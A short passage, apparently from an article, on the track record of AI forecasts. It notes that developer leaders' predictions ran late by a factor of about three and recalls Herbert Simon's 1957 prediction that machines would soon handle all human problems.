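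Developers see new models months before anyone else, which may be why their leaders' forecasts did comparatively well. Todd calculates that when these leaders expected something within six months, allowing six to 18 months for it would have been about right. But inside knowledge does not always help. In 1957, Herbert Simon was studying human thought and building some of the most advanced programs in the world when he predicted that machines would handle the full range of human problems "in a visible future". Almost seventy years later, no machine can do everything people can.
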